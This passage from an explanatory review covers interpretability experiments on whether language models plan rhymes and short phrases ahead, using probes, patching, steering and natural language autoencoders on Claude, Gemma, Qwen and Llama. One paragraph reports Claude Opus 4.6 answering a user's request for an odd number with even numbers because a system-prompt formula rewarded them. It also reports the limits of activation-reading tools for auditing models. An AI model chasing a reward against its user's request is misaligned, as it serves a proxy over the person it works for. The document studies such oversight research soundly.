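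### What a failed patch leaves open

One reply is that the information may be spread over several positions. The patch replaced activations at the prompt's last token but left those in the story's first sentence unchanged. If the model had also represented the fox in that sentence, later positions could still read it through attention. Hanna and Ameisen say that if several features contribute to the choice of animal, researchers would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. Patching every layer at the last token changes the features at that position but not those elsewhere.

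Researchers have already found an effect that appears only when they change several parts together. *Where's the Plan?* found that replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break in Gemma-3-27B had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but replacing the outputs of five heads together switched 46% of the lines to the new rhyme. Those heads all act at one position, so the case is not quite the same, but it shows that testing components one at a time can miss a real effect.

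Researchers could test this by patching a growing number of positions near the end of the prompt while leaving the story's opening sentence in place. If the animal switched once the patch covered a few more tokens, the information had been spread over those tokens. Patching every position at every layer wouldn't settle the matter, because the model would then continue exactly as it did after the second prompt, and the animal would always change whether or not the model had chosen it in advance.

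If the model never switched animals, it might be storing the animal in the opening sentence, or it might be choosing the animal later from details such as the car and the garage. The published experiment fits both possibilities. It shows that the last token of the prompt rarely controls the animal by itself, even where a probe can predict the animal from that token fairly well. Llama-3 8B responded to the patch more often than the other models, so the last token may have some influence on the animal in that model.

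### Using probes to find places to test

Probes are more useful when researchers compare them with predictors that use only the text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, using 2,000 stories written by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model divided the stories into events and labelled each event as a change within a character, a change between characters, a change in the story's world, or some combination of these. Human readers checked a sample.

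Jung and colleagues used the activations at the end of each event to predict which kinds of change the next events would bring. They also trained two predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the story so far. The table gives the average precision for the next event. This score rises towards 1 as a predictor ranks more of the right cases above the wrong ones.

| Model | Same guess every time | Better text predictor | Activations |
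|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | .472 | .611 | .701 |
| Qwen | .430 | .602 | .643 |
| Gemma | .472 | .673 | .754 |
| Mistral | .466 | .575 | .656 |

For OLMo, the probes on the activations beat constant guessing by .229, but the text predictor accounts for more than half of that gain. The probes beat constant guessing for at least four events ahead in every model, but they beat both text predictors only for the next event. Most of the apparent long-range foresight could therefore come from what the story had already made likely. A stronger text predictor might remove the remaining advantage too, and summaries of only the recent text did come closer to matching the probes in three of the four models.

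Even with good controls, a probe can find information that the model isn't using. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from the training of Pythia-6.9B. A probe could detect from the activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's output layer expressed the difference. Probes that used only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the information was in the activations. But the output layer reads activations along its own directions, which had not yet lined up with the direction the probe had found.

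Jung and colleagues therefore also tried steering. They took the direction their probe used to predict changes between characters and added it to the activations throughout a new story. In OLMo, adding the direction at one of the higher strengths raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, where the probes had been most accurate, both adding and subtracting reduced the share at higher strengths, and much of the text broke down. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether its direction could control these events.

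The success in OLMo does not yet show that the model plans. Jung and colleagues steered the model throughout the story, which also changed how often the other kinds of event occurred. A direction can push a story towards quarrels and friendships even if the model doesn't normally use it to prepare for them. To show that the model does use it this way, researchers would need to steer at a single point in the story and check both the next event and the words leading up to it.

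Probes can help researchers decide which activations to patch. A ten-token line in a 64-layer model has 640 combinations of layer and position, and testing each one may require many sampled continuations. If a probe beats text-only predictors at a few of these, researchers can reasonably start there. *Where's the Plan?* used probes this way, but in most of its models, patching at the line break had almost no effect, even though the probes had detected the rhyme there.

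## What do the rhyming experiments on Claude show?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the activations at a line break does change the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found this without training a probe, by tracing back the features that led to the last word the model had written, "rabbit". Important parts of the computation took place at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and features for the meaning at the end of the line to make "rabbit" the most probable word.

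### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other. To make it, Lindsey and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder of 30 million features and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The graph can therefore show that the last position used information from the line break, but not why the model attended to it. The graph also describes the replacement network, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

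In the carrot couplet, features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Just before the last word of the second line, the features from the line break activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next token. Features for the "ab" sound, which "grab" shares with "rabbit" and "habit", also contribute.

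The model thus represents both the rhyme sound, which is a shared constraint, and at least two particular endings. Two active candidates suggest weighted options rather than a single target. Features for other rhymes may also have been active at the line break without appearing in the graph, because it starts from "rabbit" and leaves out features that contributed little to that word.

### Changing the features at the line break

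To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the candidate words and the rhyme sound at the line break. In other runs, they added features for different words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word. If the model had no lookahead, suppression would have had no effect.

When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The attribution graph shows that features for "habit" were already active before the intervention, which suggests Claude had two weighted candidates rather than a single target. The graph doesn't show how close the two were in strength. Claude took its most probable token at every step, so even a small lead for "rabbit" at the line break could have determined the whole line.

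Lindsey and colleagues then tried the same intervention at other positions, one token at a time. Each time, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which had played the same role in another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green", it should have worked best just before the last word. It had no effect there, so later positions seem to retrieve the ending from the line break.

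However, the sweep covered only these features, and different features promote "rabbit" by the end of the line. The model could therefore have narrowed its choice partway through the line, using features that the sweep did not cover.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

To test whether a stored ending affects words before the last one, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, starting from the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break appear in this graph too, where they activate features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "a powerful habit", which suits the other candidate ending, "habit". The same representation therefore helped cause both the last word and a word leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's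 definition of backward planning requires.

This result is strong evidence that Claude was writing towards a word. A model that was keeping both endings open would be unlikely to write "like a starving", which suits "rabbit" far better than "habit". Both candidates were active, but a model can represent two words and still write phrases that suit the stronger one.

The start of the line is harder to interpret. "His hunger was" works equally well before "like a starving rabbit" and "a powerful habit". The model may have chosen those three words because they suited both endings, or because they are a natural way to follow a line about grabbing a carrot. The graphs for "rabbit" and "like" don't show which explanation is right, so the model could have kept both endings open at first and then aimed at "rabbit" from the fourth word.

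### Adding a target to other poems

Lindsey and colleagues also let the model rewrite the whole second line while they changed the features at the line break. They took 500 samples in each experiment to estimate how often each last word appeared. The model changed the structure of the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention.

The researchers then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without the added features the model continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a poem about boxes of books, adding "rabbit" produced a line about stories "that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit".

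The hopping pages suggest that "rabbit" affected the line well before its last word. Other lines led up to the added word less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". "Green" also does not rhyme with "light", so the intervention overrode the rhyme that the model normally keeps in a couplet.

The 70% figure shows that Claude can write towards a target word when researchers supply one. It doesn't show that Claude normally holds only one target, because a strong added feature could outweigh several weaker candidates. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. If the 25 poems were typical, success in every poem with such features would account for only about 50 of the 70 percentage points, so adding a word must sometimes have worked in poems where the researchers would have found no planned word.

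Lindsey and colleagues say they may have found no planned word in the other half because the transcoder had no feature for it, or because the model may not always plan. They call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism at work in a particular context. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases they present are not a random sample of what Claude does.

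The features may also be less specific than their labels. In a poem about rain, adding the "rabbit" feature produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The feature seems to have represented an animal that English has several words for. A model could therefore settle on a concept at the line break and choose the word for it later.

### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder uses two networks, which start as copies of the model under study, to turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the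 activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the accuracy score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the one for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two Haiku models.

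At the line break after "grab it", the explanation contained "rabbit" more than a dozen times and "habit" twice. One suggested line ended "the habit of a rabbit", and another was "That silly habit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation as a sign that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". The explanation also fits the evidence from Haiku that both words were candidates, with "rabbit" the stronger. But the number of mentions doesn't measure how strong each candidate was, and the verbalizer generates text by random sampling, so a second explanation of the same activation would probably differ.

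The verbalizer may also have worked out the rhyme itself. It started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could probably produce "rabbit" from an activation that represented only a carrot and the sound of "grab it". Its training before the reinforcement learning may have encouraged such guesses, because it learned from summaries in which another Claude model described what a language model would use to predict the next words of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain. Probes have the same weakness, so researchers also need to change the activation and see what the model writes.

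### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To do this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one, which gave a difference Δ. They then replaced the model's activation *h* at the line break with

*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

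The number α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, although "mouse" appeared far more often than "house" in the edited explanation. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Activations at the line break can therefore influence the ending in Opus 4.6, as they can in Haiku. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model prepares for that ending, because the new line still begins "His hunger was like a", as the original did, and "starving" would have suited a mouse as well as "ferocious" does.

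Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely in general. Changing "carrots" to "cheese" may also have led the model to treat the first line as being about cheese and arrive at a mouse by association. Researchers could separate these effects by editing only the food or only the ending.

In an experiment on a different task, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of one token without naming the answer, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. Editing an explanation can therefore affect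 information that the model uses to choose its answer, but this does not show that the couplet edit worked the same way.

In the couplet, steering succeeded only about half the time. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of completions ended on "mouse" or "house", because some partly broke down. One read "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another ended with a remark in brackets about its humorous context.

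Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their edit did not create a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest three possible reasons:

- The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one they changed, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model.
- The plan may be spread over several tokens.
- The reconstructor may have reproduced the plan imperfectly.

They also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Haiku, they used an autoencoder for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain the different results, but the models also differ. Repeating the test at several layers of Opus 4.6 would help show which matters.

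### When the explanation is wrong

Parts of the explanation for the carrot couplet are false. It contains the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. It also gives the final token as "rabbit" followed by a line break, although the line ended in "it". These errors make the explanation less trustworthy as evidence of a plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, warns that the verbalizer could make similar errors about a model's reasoning, which would be harder to check than errors about the text.

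To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on a range of texts and had another model check the explanations. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about its details. For example, a passage on Korean historical records led to an explanation that named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of nearby tokens. Removing a true claim from an explanation generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

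Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for themes and repeated information. This is of limited help with a rhyme, because a particular last word is a detail, and explanations are less reliable about details. The planned word might not recur at nearby tokens either, since in Haiku its features were active only at the line break. Checking that the model went on to write "rabbit" doesn't help much, because a verbalizer could have guessed the rhyme correctly. That makes the steering experiment better evidence, even though it worked only about half the time.

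Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit models, including Opus 4.6, before release. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that the team did not yet consider tools that turn activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey added that the company needs such tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it.

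### Replacing one good rhyme with another

Neither "green" nor "mouse" rhymes with the first line it followed in these experiments. Replacing the expected ending with another word that does rhyme is a better test of whether the model is aiming at one word, because the rhyme sound stays the same. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight".

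The researchers used the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, this method finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the direction does not depend on one particular poem. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

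Both words rhyme with "night", so a representation of the rhyme sound alone cannot explain the change. The intervention also changed a word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning". The example is therefore clearer evidence of writing towards a particular word than the lines that ended on "green" or "mouse".

However, the researchers exchanged the two directions at every token, including the one just before "coming". The model may have chosen "fight" only after writing "Prepared to face the", rather than at the line break. "Morning" also often appears with "light", so the added direction may have made both words more likely by association. Exchanging the directions only at the line break, in many couplets, would show whether the representation there is enough to change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

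## Do open-weight models write towards a rhyme?

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers cannot repeat its experiments on them. They have instead looked for rhyme planning in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

Four studies changed the activations of open-weight models while the models wrote rhyming lines. Maar and colleagues compared the most models, and Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind rhymes in the Qwen3 family. *Where's the Plan?* looked for the position in the text that controls the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break result in small models.

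| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Where | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Added the average difference between two rhyme sounds | Last word of the first line, or the line break | New rhyme about as common as the correct one without steering, in most models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Turned down features for one sound and turned up those for another | End of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models |
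| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6 to 70 billion | Replaced activations with those from another poem | Last word of the first line, or the line break | Last word effective in most models, line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Added and subtracted features, or replaced activations | Every position, with extra tests at the line break | None from the line break |

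The studies disagree about where in the text a model stores the rhyme and about whether the words in between prepare for it. Both disagreements need explaining.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, sets of words that all rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". For each of 20 pairs of families, they took 20 first lines ending in one sound, steered the model towards the other sound, and sampled 50 second lines for each. They added the steering vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and kept the layer and position that worked best.

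In most models, steered lines ended on the new sound about as often as unsteered lines ended on the correct one. Steering did much worse only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. Because rhyming words often share a spelling, the vector might have swapped one word ending for another. To check this, Maar and colleagues looked separately at first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, and the results hardly changed.

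Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Maar and colleagues multiplied every vector by the same number, but Jacopin found that the vectors differ greatly in length, from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. When Jacopin repeated the experiment, steering reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B rhymed from 60% to 30%, but made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. However, a vector's length is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations it is added to, and Jacopin repeated the experiment on only three of the 23 models.

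Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% counting rhymes that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Hanna and Ameisen then found the features for the rhyme sound at the end of each first line and multiplied their activations by −3. At the same position, they took the features for a different sound from another couplet and multiplied those activations by 7.

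In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the lines then ended on the new rhyme, or up to 60% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. That is not far below these models' normal rhyming rate. It may understate the effect, because Qwen3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the method for finding these features missed some. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the larger models plan forward.

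### Is it a plan or only the cue?

It is hard to test for a plan at the last word of the first line, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Suppose the first line ends in "wing", and steering makes the activations there resemble those for "height". A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line will attend back to those activations and write a rhyme for "height", such as "light". Changing "wing" to "height" in the prompt would have the same effect, and that wouldn't be evidence of a plan.

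Models do seem to look back in this way. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes an attention head in Llama 3.2 that attends from the final token to the word the model has to rhyme with and carries forward its approximate sound. The paper calls it a "phoneme mover head".

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in the larger Qwen3 models. The model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line of a couplet. Near the end of the line, features that respond to the closing words of a line of poetry activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where the features for the rhyme sound are. When the researchers strengthened these near-the-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens too soon, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they weakened the same features, fewer than 20% of the lines rhymed,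 although all of them had rhymed before.

The two attention heads that Maar and colleagues patched in Gemma2 9B behave similarly. Across four couplets, patching them recovered 59% to 93% of the shift towards the new ending. The heads attend to the end of the first line from every position in the second, but they usually have a substantial effect on the next word only towards the end of the second line.

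This explanation also fits the fact that steering on the last word works best in the lower layers, where a model is still identifying the word it has read. In *Where's the Plan?*, one pair of first lines differed only in ending on "dark" or "night". The researchers copied the activations for "night" over those for "dark" in the first layer, which is almost the same as replacing "dark" with "night" in the prompt, and the model wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light".

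So a new rhyme alone doesn't show that the model had a plan. The words before the rhyme are more informative. If the model used the cue only when choosing the last word, changing the cue wouldn't affect the earlier words. But when Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B from the "-ee" sound to "-ight", the most probable second word of the line, after "Now", changed from "it" to "all".

This could be preparation without a stored plan. The model may use the first line again before each word and favour phrases that suit its sound. Steering that line's last word would then affect both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even if the model never represented an ending in advance. The change from "it" to "all" might also be unrelated to the rhyme. Many "-ight" words are about light and darkness, so a vector averaged over lines that end in them may carry some of that meaning as well as the sound.

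### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

The line break is a better place to intervene than the word that sets the rhyme, because that word stays unchanged. *Where's the Plan?* tested both positions in 14 models. It used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt included the first three words of the second line. The researchers replaced one prompt's activations at a single position with those from the other prompt in the pair, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word.

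In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than a probe one token later, which suggested that the line break might matter in all three. The table shows the share of 100 lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
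|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, the figure for the line break was 7% or lower. These models must take the rhyme from the first line's last word, even where a probe can read it at the line break. The activations there may contain the sound only because that position attended to the word before it.

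Patching Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers one at a time shows that only the last word controls the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30, the last word's influence falls sharply and the line break's rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The researchers call this a handoff, and it distinguishes Gemma-3-27B from the other models. The peak estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. Steering vectors built from many more prompts showed the same handoff, with success rates at the line break of 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40.

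The five attention heads that together change the rhyme are in layers 28 and 30. Three of them attend almost entirely from the line break to the last word of the first line. To trace this route, the researchers ran a prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The rhyme switched in 57% of the lines, which is 90% of the highest rate reached by patching the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect.

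This is good evidence that the rhyme moves from one position to another inside the model, but the line break may receive just a copy of the cue. If the heads carry over only the sound of "fear", that sound is available at a second position, but the model has not begun to choose an ending.

*Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the line break or does so only when researchers insert something there. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model partly answers this. When they blocked attention to the first line's last word, the model still rhymed and planned well. The rhyme could only have come from the line break, which held the model's own activations. Blocking attention to the line break alone also did little harm, but blocking both made the model perform badly. Gemma-3-27B can therefore use either position, though its lines led up to the rhyme best when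 both were available.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B, which *Where's the Plan?* did not test. That model has far fewer parameters than Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which do not use the line break, so size alone cannot explain which models do. Nobody has yet identified what in the design or training of these two Gemma models leads them to use it.

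### Smaller models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported a planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. One had a third line ending in "about" and a fourth that broke off at "And found a hidden passage". At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and added a feature for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the change was made at the last token of the prompt, which raised it to 0.46.

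A corrected version from July 2026 reports instead that the intervention has no effect at the line break and works only at the position immediately before the rhyme. An effect there cannot be evidence of planning, because no words remain before the rhyme for the model to prepare.

Jacopin also showed that the position of the peak means little. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, usually on the word each one promotes, though the effect was far weaker. A feature that promotes a word has its most direct route to the output at the last token, whether or not the model decides anything at that point.

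*Planning or Improvisation?* therefore also let the models write the whole fourth line. With the "around" feature added at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the intervention. But the rhyme stayed the same, as in the typical line "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

The number of lines ending in "-ound" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but the increase was misleading because some of these lines repeated the inserted word or ended on it. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number ending in "-ound" fell from 17 to zero. The results of any steering experiment can mislead in this way if the inserted word itself counts as a success.

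Jacopin had chosen the features because they promote particular words, so they might be the wrong ones for changing a plan. The last test did not use features. It used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced the activations at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with those from the other poem. The next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma 2 2B produced the right rhyme for its own poem in only 28% of these lines, so even a perfect patch might have changed no more than about 350 of them, though that is still far more than 11.

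The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, but the model did not use the difference to choose its rhyme.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its researchers gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that promoted a later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next word and at least one word between it and the later word, and remove the later word from the line. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final step, and the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

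The test's conditions require a feature for one particular word, so a feature for the sound alone would not count. Some of the features that led to "habit" do respond to sounds. The result is evidence against the model having already chosen a target word in this couplet, but the test could have missed a constraint shared by several possible words, such as their sound.

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in models as small as one billion parameters, but most of the apparent conflict with these findings comes from where in the text each study intervened. Maar and colleagues' method works in every model at the last word of the first line, but has a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Jacopin's sweep included the last word of the first line, "about", and found no effect there either. However, the "around" feature is in layer 22 of 26, and steering on the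 last word works mainly in the lower layers, so the intervention was probably at too late a layer to change the cue for the rhyme.

Jacopin claims only that none of these tests found a plan at the line break, not that small models never plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than Gemma 2 2B, by Jacopin's estimate at least a hundred times, so the Gemma results are weak evidence of whether Haiku plans.

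### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

To find out whether the rhyme shapes the rest of the line, Maar and colleagues devised the regeneration test. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a second line. After a first line ending in "brick", it might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers remove the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
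3. The model completes this fragment, and the researchers check whether the new word rhymes with "brick".

Without the first line, the model has no line ending to rhyme with. If it still produces the rhyme more often than chance, the words before the rhyme must lead towards it. Some sounds are common at the ends of lines anyway, so Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the fragments led to the other rhyme families.

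Every model scored above chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues concluded that even the smallest models they tested plan backward, though more weakly than large ones.

A fragment can also pass the test because of its subject. A first line about dusk tends to produce a second line about dusk, which may well end on "night" even if the rhyme had no influence on the model. The steered lines partly guard against this because their first lines were written for a different sound. But the steering vector may carry some meaning from the "-ight" words used to make it. Maar and colleagues limited this risk by replacing training lines when too many ended on the same word. For some rhyme families, they used five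 lines ending on each of 17 words.

The test can also miss planning. A high score shows that the middle words favour a sound, but a model can plan a rhyme and still choose middle words that leave the ending open. It might aim at "night" and write "and could not bear the", which suits "night" and dozens of other nouns. Without the first line, that fragment would rarely lead to an "-ight" word, so the line would score low and count against planning.

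Hanna and Ameisen asked a different question, whether the earlier words of a line prepare for its rhyme, and got a less favourable answer. They compared the line that Qwen3 wrote normally with the line it wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each and had the model supply it again, with the first line still in place and the steering still on. If the steered line prepares for the new rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often when completing the steered line than when completing the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both.

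Hanna and Ameisen also tried this with the steering switched off. At the end of the steered lines, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so words written towards one rhyme often suited another. At the end of the original lines, it produced the original rhyme in almost 100% of cases, but this figure is inflated because they had used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully. They concluded that Qwen3 models plan forward to a rhyme but show no strong backward planning.

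The two studies used different models and steering methods, but they probably disagree mainly because of the text the model had when it supplied the last word. In Gemma2 9B's poem about a bird, the steered fragment was "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and the original was "Soaring above where true joy will". With no first line, "golden" could easily lead to "light", while "will" is unlikely to lead to an "-ight" word, and the regeneration test would detect that difference. With a strong push towards "-ight", a model could complete the steered fragment with "light" and the original with "ignite". Both would count as the new rhyme, so the comparison would show no benefit from the steered words, even though they plainly suit "light" better.

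The steered Qwen3 models found the new rhyme in only about 40% of cases, which would leave plenty of room for better preparation to show if steering worked moderately well on every couplet. But steering may work fully on some couplets and not at all on others. The model would then find the new rhyme after either fragment where steering works and after neither where it fails, so the two rates would be equal whether or not the middle words had prepared for anything. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

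A difference between the model families cannot be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found scores above chance. The two studies also set different standards. A model can score above chance in Maar and colleagues' test even if only some of its lines lean towards the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen required a steered line to fit the new rhyme better than a line written for another one.

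The Qwen3 results do contain signs of backward planning. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines departed from the original sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. In the two smallest models, steering changed the line no sooner than sampling did. The larger models also did slightly better on the comparison of fragments. Something about the rhyme therefore affects the earlier words in the larger models, but those words may change without leading up to the rhyme any better.

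### From a rhyme sound to a particular word

Even the most successful of these experiments changes the rhyme family, not a particular word. Averaging over lines that end in "light", "night", "flight" and many others removes most of what distinguishes them, so the resulting vector represents a constraint they share. If a model steered with it ends one line on "light" and the next on "bright", both count as successes. Patching with the activations of a single poem could in principle carry over a particular word, but *Where's the Plan?* also counted any word with the right sound as a success.

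The regeneration test has the same limitation. A score for the whole rhyme family would be high whether the model aims at "night" or chooses phrases that many "-ight" words can complete. So neither the steering results nor the regeneration scores can show whether a model is aiming at one word or keeping its options open.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards single words. They collected first lines that strongly suggested "night" as the next line's ending, and others that suggested "light". They kept only those after which the model chose the expected word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. They built a steering vector from these and added it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

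Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues describe this effect as much weaker than that of steering a whole family, and they suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Still, a shift of 50 points is considerable, and the sound alone could not produce it because both words rhyme with "tight".

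The vector may have worked through meaning, though. First lines that suggest "night" are probably about darkness or sleep, and those that suggest "light" are probably about lamps or dawn. Adding the difference could make the new line more likely to be about one of these subjects, and the model could then write the matching word without having chosen it in advance. Maar and colleagues documented this experiment for only one first line, but they mention others with similar results.

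Among open-weight models, the evidence that a model represents something more specific than a sound at the line break is thus strongest for Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* also found the handoff in this model. The single-word result is more consistent with several weighted candidates than with one target, because a vector that replaced a single target should usually have replaced the ending too.

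### Preparing a short phrase in prose

A few of the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen examined in Qwen3 14B involved features for a particular word. In one, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Such features tended to appear when the rhyming word needed a word or two to lead into it, so the model might be planning a short phrase but not the whole line.

To see what these features do outside poetry, Hanna and Ameisen took the openings of 100 sentences from simple children's stories and multiplied the features' usual activations by 3, 5 or 7. A program checked whether each continuation contained the word, and another language model judged whether it was coherent up to that point. The researchers took a sample of the continuations that passed both tests and judged by hand whether the text leading up to the word had changed to suit it.

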